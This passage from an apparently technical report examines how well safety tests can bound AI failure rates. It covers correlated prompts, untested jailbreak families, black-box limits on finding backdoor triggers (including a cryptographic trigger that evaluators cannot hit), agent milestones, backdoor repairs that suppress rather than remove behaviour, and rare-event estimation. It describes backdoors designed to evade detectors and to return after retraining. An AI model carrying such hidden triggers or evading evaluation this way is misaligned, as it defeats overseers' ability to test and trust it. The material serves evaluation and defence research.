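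These percentages are invented. To measure the first one, an evaluator needs a reference model known to have the behavior, and Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. Such a model is also an imperfect reference for hidden behaviors, because a team that reliably finds one planted trigger may be bad at finding another. A team that sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one trial, and counting it as a hundred would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

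### Correlated prompts

All these numbers are valid only if the prompts are independent, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from the same template. If a model refuses one of them, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra prompt adds less information than an independent one would.

The usual correction uses the average number of prompts per template, m, and the correlation ρ between results from the same template. The *effective sample size* is

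n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The effective number of prompts ranges from the full count, when results within a template are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), down to one per template, when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the full count is divided by 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Measured correlations can be much higher. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, about 45 questions come from each underlying rule and the correlation is about 0.9. The effective sample size is about 130, a fortieth of the nominal size, and the top three models are statistically indistinguishable. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses, but the same 350 prompts recur across models and settings,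 so the effective sample size is about 1,716.

Putting the effective sample size, n_eff, into the zero-failure bound is a rough method that raises the bound for the 520 prompts from 0.57% to 1.9%. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates. With the same correlation, this model gives a bound of about 1.2%, so the clean result is weaker evidence than it first appeared under either method.

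A clean test also cannot be used to estimate ρ, because correlation can't be measured when every result is the same. The evaluator has to use a value from another model or behavior, which may be wrong for a backdoor. For example, if one template contains the trigger, the model may fail on all 25 of its prompts.

### From tested families to untested ones

Defense E passed 2,000 attempts without a failure. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.15%. This bound applies only to new attempts with the same twenty triggers, so it doesn't limit how often the defense could fail on a trigger that wasn't tested.

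To say something about other triggers, suppose that each of the twenty represents a different attack family and that the evaluator drew the families at random from all those that exist. The family is now the unit, so n is 20. If a share s of all families could survive the defense, and testing always exposed a surviving family, the chance of drawing twenty blocked ones would be (1 − s)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

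s = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

If none of the twenty jailbreak families in a sample survives, up to 13.9% of all families could still survive, at 95% confidence. Testing more prompts per family doesn't lower that bound, because even a million attempts with each would leave only twenty families in the sample. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 families with no survivors, far more than the seven types of jailbreak in the survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues.

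Littlewood and Strigini ask how far one should trust a method of building software that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. If nothing else is known about the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For twenty blocked families this is 21/22, which leaves a 4.5% chance that the next family drawn gets through. This figure is lower than the 13.9% upper limit because it is an average over the possible values of s.

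Both calculations overstate the strength of the defense because they assume that attack families are drawn at random. Evaluators test the families they know about, which developers have also read about and trained against. A family unknown to both groups is more likely to still work, and it can't be in the sample. There is also no agreed list of families to draw from, and dividing the same attacks into narrower families would change n.

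Known attack families also differ too much for tests of one to replace tests of another. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested both models with fixed rewrites of harmful requests and with attacks that use persuasion or adapt to the model's answers. The fixed rewrites almost never worked. The other attacks accounted for 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 97% on Fable 5. Maple and colleagues found that even different settings of a single attack can succeed on different requests.

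Some statisticians avoid counting families by estimating the *missing mass*, the probability that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen. The classic estimate, from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once. If a company logs 2,000 independent failures and 30 of them are the only examples of their type, about 1.5% of future failures should be of new types. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on the probability of unseen failures that stays valid no matter when the evaluator stops testing. This matters because evaluators tend to stop when the results look good, which invalidates a bound designed for a fixed number of trials.

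The missing mass weights each type of failure by how often it occurs, which suits a company worried about ordinary use. Estimating it still requires independent draws from the distribution that matters. If the test has found no failures, the missing mass is the whole failure rate, so for a fixed number of prompts, n, its upper limit is again about 3/n.

### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

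The argument so far assumes that the model receives the same mix of prompts in use as in the test. Without that assumption, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate after release, because a trigger that never occurs in the test distribution might occur in every conversation.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, measures how wrong an evaluator can be in this situation. The evaluator sees only the model's outputs. Five quantities matter:

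- m is the number of test queries, drawn independently from the test distribution.
- e is the probability that a test query contains the trigger.
- d is the probability that an input in deployment contains it, which may be much higher.
- L is the difference between the average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it, where every loss is between 0 and 1.
- h is the chance of missing the trigger that the evaluator is willing to accept.

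The proof compares a safe model with one that gives the same answers except when the trigger is present, when it misbehaves. With probability (1 − e)ᵐ, no test query contains the trigger, so the two models produce identical records even though their true risks in deployment differ by at least dL.

Now suppose that the model under test is equally likely to be either one. When the records are identical, the evaluator's estimate of the risk will be closer to the wrong model's value half the time, and it will then be off by at least dL/2. The average error is therefore at least

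(dL/4)(1 − e)ᵐ

for at least one of the two models, whatever statistical method the evaluator uses. (The bound could be twice as high. When the records are identical, the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both models, and its two errors add up to at least dL, which is an average of dL/2.)

Suppose the model that turns romantic when users are in distress is tested on prompts of which one in a million expresses distress, while one message in ten does so on a companionship app, and that L is 1. After 100,000 test queries, the bound is (0.1/4) × 0.905, or about 2.3 percentage points. The true risk is either 0% or 10%, and the evaluator had less than a 10% chance of seeing any evidence of which it is.

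Meeting the trigger takes patience. The chance of missing it in all m queries is (1 − e)ᵐ, which is at most h once

m ≥ ln(1/h) / e.

If a trigger appears in one in a million queries, a tester needs about 3 million random queries for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. If the trigger works only half the time, the tester needs about 6 million for the same chance of seeing the behavior. Importance sampling can sometimes reduce these numbers by drawing more of the inputs likely to fail.

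When the trigger is part of ordinary life, testing on real conversations takes much less effort. On the companionship app, 29 randomly chosen messages would have a 95% chance of including at least one from someone in distress. Evaluators often don't test on real conversations. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. A test meant to imitate attackers doesn't need to resemble those queries, because attackers don't write like ordinary users, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare it with.

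Testing on real conversations doesn't help find a behavior triggered by a secret phrase. If the phrase consists of five random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵ possibilities, and no feasible number of random prompts will include the right one. But when part of the phrase is enough, as in some of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, a random prompt is far more likely to trigger the behavior.

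### Evaluators who adapt

A skilled evaluator uses a strange answer to one prompt to decide what to try next, rather than sampling at random. Srivastava therefore proves a second bound for evaluators who choose each query after seeing all the earlier answers.

The proof needs a trigger that leaves no trail. Srivastava uses a *hash function*, which assigns each input a number between 0 and 1 that looks random, and makes an input a trigger if its number is below e. The function comes from a family in which the numbers for any m different inputs are independent. However cleverly the evaluator picks the next query, earlier answers without a hit reveal nothing about it, and its chance of being a trigger is still e. The chance of at least one hit in m queries is at most me, and the average error in the worst case is at least

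(eL/4)(1 − me).

This result is much weaker than the first. Its bound contains e where the first has d, because triggers scattered at random are, on average, equally rare in the test and in deployment. If e is one in a million, L is 1 and the evaluator makes 100,000 queries, the error is at least 0.00002 percentage points. So even an adaptive evaluator can't measure a one-in-a-million risk with far fewer than a million queries. The theorem doesn't prove that an adaptive evaluator will miss a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use.

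Srivastava's example uses a cryptographic function that anyone who knows it can compute forwards, but only the holder of a secret key can run backwards. Each input to the model includes a random number and a proposed solution, and the model misbehaves only if the function turns the solution into that number. An attacker with the key can trigger the misbehavior every time, so d is 1. An evaluator without the key has practically no chance of triggering it, whatever strategy they use.

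This argument assumes that such functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the evaluator can't compute the function even in the forward direction. Otherwise the evaluator could pick a solution, compute the matching number and trigger the behavior.

Srivastava's results all concern the worst case, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The results also assume that the hidden model is indistinguishable from the safe one on every input without the trigger. A model that learned its backdoor from a few hundred examples may well respond oddly to inputs that resemble the trigger, and an adaptive evaluator can follow up on those responses. The theorems do show that no test of outputs alone can certify every possible model with a practical number of queries. They do not cover white-box access, meaning access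 to the model's weights and internal activity.

### Agents that act over many steps

A safety guarantee for each action weakens when a model works as an agent, taking many actions in a row. If an evaluator knows only that each turn of a conversation is safe with probability at least 99%, the guaranteed probability that all 50 turns of a conversation are safe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens this guarantee by dividing conversations into modes. It separately bounds the risk of staying in a mode and the risk of moving between modes, then finds the worst path.

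When an agent must pass every stage of a long task to cause harm, an evaluator can estimate its chance of completing the task by multiplying its chances of passing each stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that start an agent at each milestone of such a task and check whether it reaches the next. The paper reanalyzes a published test of two early Gemini models on a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten attempts at each milestone.

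If all forty attempts at each of the four milestones fail, the success rate at each one could still be as high as 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence, since (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is about 0.025. The chance of passing all four in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have shown only that its success rate is at most 8.8%.

A deployed agent may get many attempts, and the risk then depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the clean test record to calculate how many attempts the agent can make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the limit is 169 attempts, which a computer-assisted proof raises to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a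 failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record gives a limit of just 10 attempts.

Saved progress also changes how much testing a given guarantee requires. When each failure erases all progress, the number of clean results needed for a four-milestone task grows with the fourth root of the number of attempts allowed, so allowing 10,000 times as many attempts requires about ten times as much testing. When the agent keeps all its progress, the amount of testing needed grows in direct proportion to the number of attempts. These growth rates hold as long as the agent remains unlikely to complete the task.

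Those guarantees depend on an assumption that the test doesn't check. At each milestone, the agent's chance of success in use must never exceed its chance in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the task. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its failures, finds a route around a milestone, or succeeds at several milestones because of a shared cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds at everything in a fraction r of its campaigns and at nothing in the rest. Tests of single milestones would show a success rate of r, and multiplying two of them would give r², but the agent completes both milestones with probability r.

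A backdoor can be a shared cause of this kind. Suppose a trigger is present in 8.8% of campaigns and makes the agent succeed at every step. The agent then completes the four-milestone task in 8.8% of campaigns, about 1,460 times the rate calculated by multiplying the success rates of the four milestones.

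## Does a low attack success rate mean the behavior is gone?

Even when an evaluator knows and tests the trigger, a fall in its attack success rate (ASR) can mean three things. The defense may have removed the behavior from the model. It may have only weakened the behavior, so that a little more training or a better-chosen input can restore it. Or the trigger may still work but produce output that the scorer doesn't count.

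If defense B is a filter, the model's weights are as the attacker left them, and all nineteen blocked behaviors return when someone runs the model without it. This is *suppression*, which means the behavior no longer appears but the model can still produce it. *Removal* would mean that the model is no closer to the behavior than a model that never had it. The literature uses these words loosely. For instance, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines removal-based defenses as ones that "attempt to suppress backdoor behaviour after insertion".

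Showing removal therefore takes a comparison with a clean model, and an ASR near zero can't replace it.

### Outputs that the scorer misses

A 2026 replication of two published removal techniques used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both models had been fine-tuned so that a phrase giving the year as 2024 triggered a fixed refusal: "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." Under the original attack success rate, an attack counted as successful only if the answer contained that exact text.

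The first technique switches off the attention heads (the units that make up the attention mechanism) most involved in the backdoor. On Llama-2, switching off 32 heads lowered the attack success rate from 99.6% to 65.2% on 256 triggered prompts that were not in the fine-tuning data. But 58 of the 256 answers contained some variation of "We are sorry", and counting every kind of refusal as a success gave a rate of about 99%. In terms of the formula for judging errors, the true success rate hardly changed, but the share of successes that the scorer recognized fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

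The second technique computes a "backdoor vector" from the activity of those heads and subtracts it at one layer of the model. It appeared to cut the ASR by 95% on Llama-2 and by 75% on Qwen. The replication also measured how often triggered prompts got good answers again, using a *behavioral attack success rate*:

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after the repair) / (share expected without the trigger).

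On Llama-2, 30.5% of the answers were good, compared with an expected 65.6%, so the BASR was 53.6%. On Qwen, 20.7% were good, compared with an expected 73.8%, for a BASR of 72.0%. Both models had started with a BASR at or near 100%, so the reductions were only 46% and 28%.

Those reductions come from the layer that did best on the new score. On Llama-2, the ASR was lowest at layer 20, where 69.5% of the answers were slight rewordings of the same refusal. Layer 11 produced ten times as many good answers as layer 20. Choosing the layer by ASR would therefore have restored good answers to only about 3% of triggered prompts, a BASR reduction of about 5%.

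A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified each answer as good, strange, wrong or refused. In a check of 280 answers, it disagreed with the human labeler on 24. The labeler reviewed those 24 and judged the model wrong on 13, which gives it an accuracy of 95.4%. However, this figure depends on the labeler reviewing their own labels.

A more serious limitation is that the BASR counts every bad answer against the defense, even those caused by damage from the repair. Switching off heads made both models refuse some harmless requests that contained no trigger, so the 72% that remained on Qwen is best read as an upper limit on how much of the backdoor survived. The replication also tested only one kind of backdoor, which produces a fixed answer, in two older models.

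### When the attacker's action disappears but the task still fails

A repair can also stop the attacker's chosen action without making the system work again. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in *world models*, which are learned simulators that predict how a scene will change after each action. A separate controller uses these predictions to choose actions. When a trigger, such as a red patch, appears in the camera image, the controller tends to choose an action the attacker selected in advance.

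The researchers tried to repair the models with clean data, without knowing the trigger. They used fine-tuning, two kinds of pruning (switching off parts of the network), and NAD (training the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself). The results below are for a simulated arm that has to reach a target. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered steps on which the arm's action closely matched the attacker's.

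| Repair | ASR | Task success without trigger | Task success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 78% | 10.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 39.2% | 81% | 8% |
| Fine-pruning, 10% | 38.7% | 82% | 7% |
| Adversarial pruning, 10% | 86.3% | 80% | 3% |
| Adversarial pruning, 20% | 61.5% | 77% | 5% |
| Adversarial pruning, 80% | 23.1% | 32% | 16% |
| NAD | 27.2% | 67% | 5% |

Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD cut the attack success rate by more than half, but the arm still failed at least 92% of the time when the trigger was present. Only the heaviest pruning raised the arm's success rate with the trigger above 10%, and it ruined the arm's performance without the trigger.

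The gap is even wider for a simulated walking robot. After 20% adversarial pruning, its ASR was 0%, yet it scored 920 without the trigger and 22 with it. The trigger patch alone doesn't explain such failures, since a robot using a clean world model scored 940 with or without it. Fine-tuning doesn't explain them either. A fine-tuned backdoored model scored 952 without the trigger and 17 with it, while a clean model given the same fine-tuning scored above 950 in both conditions. More aggressive fine-tuning eventually closed the gap, but also reduced the robot's ordinary score by about 30%.

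After these repairs, an attacker who wanted the arm to move in a particular direction would lose much of the benefit, but one who only wanted it to fail would lose almost nothing. The residual-risk formula needs a separate success rate and severity for each of these harms, and the ASR in this test covers only movement in the attacker's chosen direction. All these results come from simulated tasks, with world models small enough to train in a research laboratory.

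### Backdoors designed to work rarely

Attackers may also want a low ASR, because a backdoor that seldom works is harder to notice. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, partly trained the backdoor out of ordinary backdoored image classifiers, stopping when the ASR was low but above zero. Four detection methods that had identified the original models as backdoored all classified the weakened versions as clean.

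One of the four, DeBackdoor, searches for the most effective trigger it can find. On a model that classifies traffic signs, the best trigger scored 0.99 out of 1 with the original backdoor, 0.15 with the weakened one and 0.10 with no backdoor. On the measure the detector uses, the weakened model was therefore much closer to the clean model than to the original backdoored one.

Riaz and Yu then tested whether the weakened backdoor was still useful to an attacker. They computed small changes that pushed an image toward the attacker's label, and counted the steps needed. Triggered images on weakened models took about two steps, while ordinary images on clean models took about 30. This is evidence that part of the backdoor remained, but the two cases differ in both the model and the image. Also testing triggered images on a clean model would have shown how much of the difference came from the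 trigger.

The threat they describe depends on the attacker having a copy of the model. If a given input always gets the same result, a supplier whose backdoor works on 5% of triggered inputs can expect to find one that works after privately trying about 20. That input will work every time on the deployed model. The 5% is an average over inputs, and it can hide a few attacks that always work, just as defense B's average over triggers does.

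Defense A's 5% attack success rate might mean more protection if the defender had achieved it by training the model further after downloading it. The supplier's copy would then differ from the deployed model, so an input that worked on one might fail on the other. Riaz and Yu studied only image classifiers and only one way of weakening a backdoor.

### What brief retraining brings back

The most direct way to tell whether a repair removed a backdoor or only suppressed it is to compare how quickly the repaired model and a clean model learn the backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) did this with image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They repaired backdoored models with several methods, then briefly retrained them on a small set of images, a few of which contained the trigger. Across their settings, the attack success rate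 returned to an average of about 82% for models repaired with ANP (adversarial pruning) and 85% for models repaired with FST (a form of fine-tuning), two leading methods.

The next table covers the setting where the retraining set had 1,000 images, one to ten of which contained the trigger. Each figure is the mean over four kinds of backdoor.

| Model | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
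|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired using the true trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 4.6% |

The ASR before retraining is a poor predictor of the ASR afterward. Models repaired with FST have the lowest initial rate of any repair, the same as a model that never had a backdoor, but they relearn the behavior almost completely when retrained. Models repaired with PAM, a method that Min and colleagues developed in response to these results, have a higher initial rate that barely changes with retraining.

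The comparison with the clean model shows that these few images were not enough to plant a new backdoor, but this holds only for small numbers of triggered images. Min and colleagues warn that with ten images containing a simple patch, the clean model's ASR would also have risen significantly.

They traced the difference to how far each repair had moved the model from its backdoored state. They mixed the two sets of weights,

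W(t) = (1 − t) × W_backdoored + t × W_repaired,

and measured the ASR as t went from 1, the repaired model, toward 0. With most methods, the ASR had risen above 20% by the time the weights were an even mix. With the repair that used the true trigger, it stayed low until more than 80% of the mix came from the backdoored model. That repair teaches the model to give the right label to triggered images, much as Riaz and Yu did to weaken their backdoors. They stopped once the ASR was low enough, so the same kind of training can remove a backdoor or merely hide it, depending on how far it goes.

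Other researchers have looked for remains of a backdoor without retraining the model. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) compares a defended model's internal activity with that of the original backdoored model, and reports that the two stayed highly similar across various defenses even though the ASR was low. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a backdoor in models that process both images and text depends on a few directions in the weight changes made by fine-tuning. Existing defenses left at least 93% of the change along those directions, measured by its squared size, while the paper's own method left at most 17%. That method is designed to remove exactly those directions, so this measure favors it.

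### Retraining tests on language models

Min and colleagues left language models to future work. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) have since run a similar test on *adapters*, small sets of added weights that people share to customize a language model. Most of their experiments used a Qwen model of half a billion weights, with a backdoor that made it produce malicious shell commands.

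Their first repair removed the main direction in which a trigger changes the output, and did this for each part of the adapter. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 70.3% to 0.0% on 1,000 queries. They then trained this and other repaired models on five poisoned examples and measured the ASR after each pass.

| Starting point | Before retraining | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
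| One direction removed | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Li and Kim's projection, two versions | 0% | 92% and 97% | 100% |
| Base model, no adapter | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| DSE | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DSE-BA | 0% | 0% | 25% |

After three passes, every model in the table reached 100%. The base model, which had never had the backdoor, needed two passes to learn it, while the first repaired adapter needed one. Something had therefore survived the repair, but it saved an attacker only one pass over five examples.

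Fu and Gao also varied how much of the backdoor they removed. Over six rounds of editing, the adapter's remaining internal response to the trigger fell from 58% of its original size to 12%, and the ASR after one pass of relearning fell from 100% to 0%. The ordinary ASR was already zero after the first round, so it could not have tracked this progress. The size of the adapter's weights didn't explain the result. A poisoned adapter with random noise added relearned the behavior in one pass, but shuffling a poisoned adapter's columns, which preserved its overall size, made it relearn as slowly as the base model.

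DSE, the proposed replacement for the six rounds, removes six of the adapter's eight directions at once, or about two-thirds of the adapter by size. Its perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts good answers (lower is better), was 24.1. This is only slightly better than the 24.6 from disabling the adapter, which resisted retraining equally well. DSE-BA fills the empty directions with weights from a clean adapter and scored 6.5, but the defender must already have a clean adapter.

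Most of the retraining results come from only twelve test prompts, so an ASR of 92% means eleven successes. With 50 prompts and three repetitions, the ASR for DSE-BA after two passes was 43% rather than 25%. An adapter trained only on clean examples had about the same ASR in that test. On a larger Qwen model, DSE also kept the backdoor from returning after one pass, but it failed on InternLM2.5-1.8B, where the backdoor returned with an ASR of 100%. These results don't show how a backdoor learned during the original training of a much larger model would behave.

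### Repairs that held up

Some repairs survive retraining, such as PAM on image classifiers. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) later found that PAM's repairs held after retraining for some conventional backdoors, such as BadNets, but not for others, including Narcissus. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, had an average ASR of 12.48% after the researchers tried to reactivate the backdoors. Retraining results, like ordinary ASR, therefore vary by attack family.

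For language models, the most encouraging results come from defenses that plant a harmless backdoor and then train it out, such as Locphylax. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes 115 experiments of this kind. Planting the new backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and training it out removed almost all the rest. When a model had several backdoors, removing one whose trigger was known also removed 52 of the 60 others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also found, in Llama-3.1-8B, that training a model out of one backdoor can remove others.

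These results are useful for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger. But they measure whether the model still responds to the trigger, so they can't show whether it would relearn the behavior faster than a clean model. In the agent experiments, recognizing a trigger and acting on it were separable, so a model may stop misbehaving while still detecting the trigger.

The approach doesn't automatically transfer to every kind of model. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) adapted a version designed for image tasks to a system that retrieves documents for a search agent. The defender's own backdoor worked 100% of the time after it was trained in and 0% after it was trained out, but the original backdoor persisted. The defender can directly check only whether their own backdoor is gone, and in this case that check was misleading about the original.

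### Who can retrain the model?

To bring a backdoor back by retraining, an attacker must be able to change the model's weights or add examples to someone else's training data. Most people who send prompts to a company's chatbot can do neither. An attacker with full control of the weights has little need for the remains of an old backdoor, since Fu and Gao's base model learned one from scratch in two passes.

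Min and colleagues acknowledge that changing the weights is impractical for a real attacker, so they also looked for changes to the input with the same effect as retraining. Adding these to triggered images raised the attack success rate of repaired models by 66 percentage points on average, with little effect on clean models. The attacker doesn't have to alter the deployed model, but computing the changes required a copy of a repaired model. When the copy and the target had been repaired differently, the average attack success rate was 32%.

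The objection is strongest for a model that only its developer can train, and weaker for one that many people download and fine-tune on data they have not checked. Let u be the probability that such training includes enough triggered examples to bring the backdoor back. The expected ASR is then

(1 − u) × (ASR before retraining) + u × (ASR after retraining).

Using the figures in Min and colleagues' table, FST has a lower expected ASR than PAM if u is below about 1.7%, and a higher one if u is above that. A developer who keeps the weights private and controls all later training could reasonably choose FST. Someone publishing the weights would need a good reason to believe u is that small, and no test of the repaired model can provide one, because u depends on what other people will do with the model.

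## Can rare failure rates be estimated from affordable samples?

A repaired model may still produce its old behavior once in a million answers. An evaluator who tests the model directly needs about 3 million answers without a failure to conclude that the rate is below one in a million, according to the zero-failure bound. Several newer methods estimate such rates from a few hundred or a few thousand samples, but they don't all measure the same kind of rarity.

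The *elicitation probability* of a query x, written r(x), is the chance that one sampled answer to x shows the harmful behavior. The overall failure rate is the average of r(x) over all queries. A rate of one in a million could mean that every query fails once in a million answers (rarity over *outputs*) or that one query in a million fails every time (rarity over *inputs*), and many real failures combine the two.

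Defense E, which blocked all twenty triggers in 2,000 attempts, might leave either kind of risk. If each trigger still has a one in 100,000 chance of working, there is a 98% chance that all 2,000 attempts fail, but an attacker who makes a million attempts will succeed about ten times. If E instead stops all twenty completely but misses a twenty-first that nobody tested, more attempts with those twenty will not reveal it.

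### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling is a standard statistical technique for rare events. The evaluator samples answers from a *proposal model* that misbehaves more often than the model under test, then weights each answer to correct for the difference. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y under the model being tested and q(y) its probability under the proposal. Let h(y) be 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not. After k answers from the proposal, the estimated failure rate is

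(1/k) × Σᵢ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

If the proposal produces a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original model does, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

Suppose only two answers to a query are harmful. The model under test gives answer X with probability 0.00008 and answer Y with probability 0.00002, so its failure rate is one in 10,000. The proposal gives X 40% of the time and Y 10% of the time, so both have a weight (the model's probability divided by the proposal's) of 0.0002. Of 100 answers from the proposal, about 50 will be harmful, and the estimate is then 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, which matches the true failure rate. The standard error is a tenth of that. Direct sampling would need about a million answers to be as precise.

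A badly chosen proposal can be worse than none. Suppose it gives Y half the time but X only once in 100,000 answers. In 99.9% of tests with 100 answers, X never appears and the estimate is near 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining tests, a single X has a weight of 8 and raises the estimate to about 0.08, which is 800 times too high. The average over many tests is still correct, but an evaluator who runs one test will almost certainly get a stable-looking number that is too low. The proposal therefore has to fail in the same ways as the original model, but more often.

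### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure how rare harmful outputs are. They began with brute force, putting 313 harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer. In a greedy answer, the model always picks its most probable token.

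| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model appears safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 answers per request the order reversed.

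Some of the increase may come from judging errors, because a judge that scores 10,000 answers per request has many chances to make one. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the model never misbehaved. On Olmo, the false-alarm rate can't have been much above one in 50,000, since that rate alone would account for the whole 17.9%. The rate could have been higher on other models.

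Angell and colleagues built a proposal by first comparing a model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless examples. Adding the difference to the model's activity while it writes, called *activation steering*, makes it comply more often. To keep the steered model close to the original, they either blended the two models' token probabilities or let the steered model write only the opening of each answer. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

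The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for invented facts, though with only 20 queries for each. It requires access to the model's weights.

Brute-force sampling can check estimates only down to rates of about one in 10,000. The researchers excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 answers, since these gave them nothing to compare the estimates with. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², so brute force can't confirm them.

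An accurate estimate for one query is also a poor guide to the rates for similar queries. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about one in a million. Another model then wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of the request, with no attempt to attack Phi-4, and the failure rate for the worst one was 19%.

### Reaching one in a billion

Steering requires examples of the bad behavior, which are hard to collect if the model almost never shows it. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the proposal without such examples. Their method also holds the query fixed and measures how rare the behavior is across outputs to that query.

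They start with a copy of the model and add a small set of trainable weights. In each of 300 rounds, they sample 128 answers from the copy and adjust the added weights to raise a *surrogate*, a quantity that tends to rise before the failure occurs. If the failure is that a certain word appears, the surrogate is the word's log-probability averaged across all positions in the text. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model, and it gets stronger when a few answers start to dominate the importance weights. After the last round, they freeze the copy, sample new answers from it and apply the importance sampling formula.

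The tests covered 319 events on two small, older models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most events were simple, such as a given word appearing in the next 10 to 50 tokens, so the researchers could calculate accurate reference probabilities, down to about 10⁻⁹, without sampling until the word appeared. For GPT-2 events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 95% of the estimates from 128 answers were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

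For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in the longest texts, the method needed about 1,100 answers to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, while direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even counting the computation used to train the proposal, direct sampling would have taken more than 800 times as much. For a common event, training can take more computation than it saves. Estimating the probability of one sequence of words, which was 0.26%, took about 59 times as much computation with this method as with direct sampling.

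The surrogate determines which failures the method finds. If a failure can happen in two ways and the surrogate rises for only one of them, training may push the proposal toward that one and neglect the other, as in the example with answers X and Y. Yang and colleagues warn that stable importance weights don't prove that the proposal covers every way the event can occur.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a random walk that repeatedly changes part of a text and favors changes that improve a score. When Yang and colleagues gave this method slightly more computing time than their own, it estimated moderately rare events well but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute the misses to the walk's small steps, which make it hard to reach a failure with no similar texts around it.

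Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of building a proposal. They periodically shift effort toward unfinished answers whose internal activity suggests that a failure is more likely. On safety-related tasks, they report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling gives.

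### Searching for rare inputs

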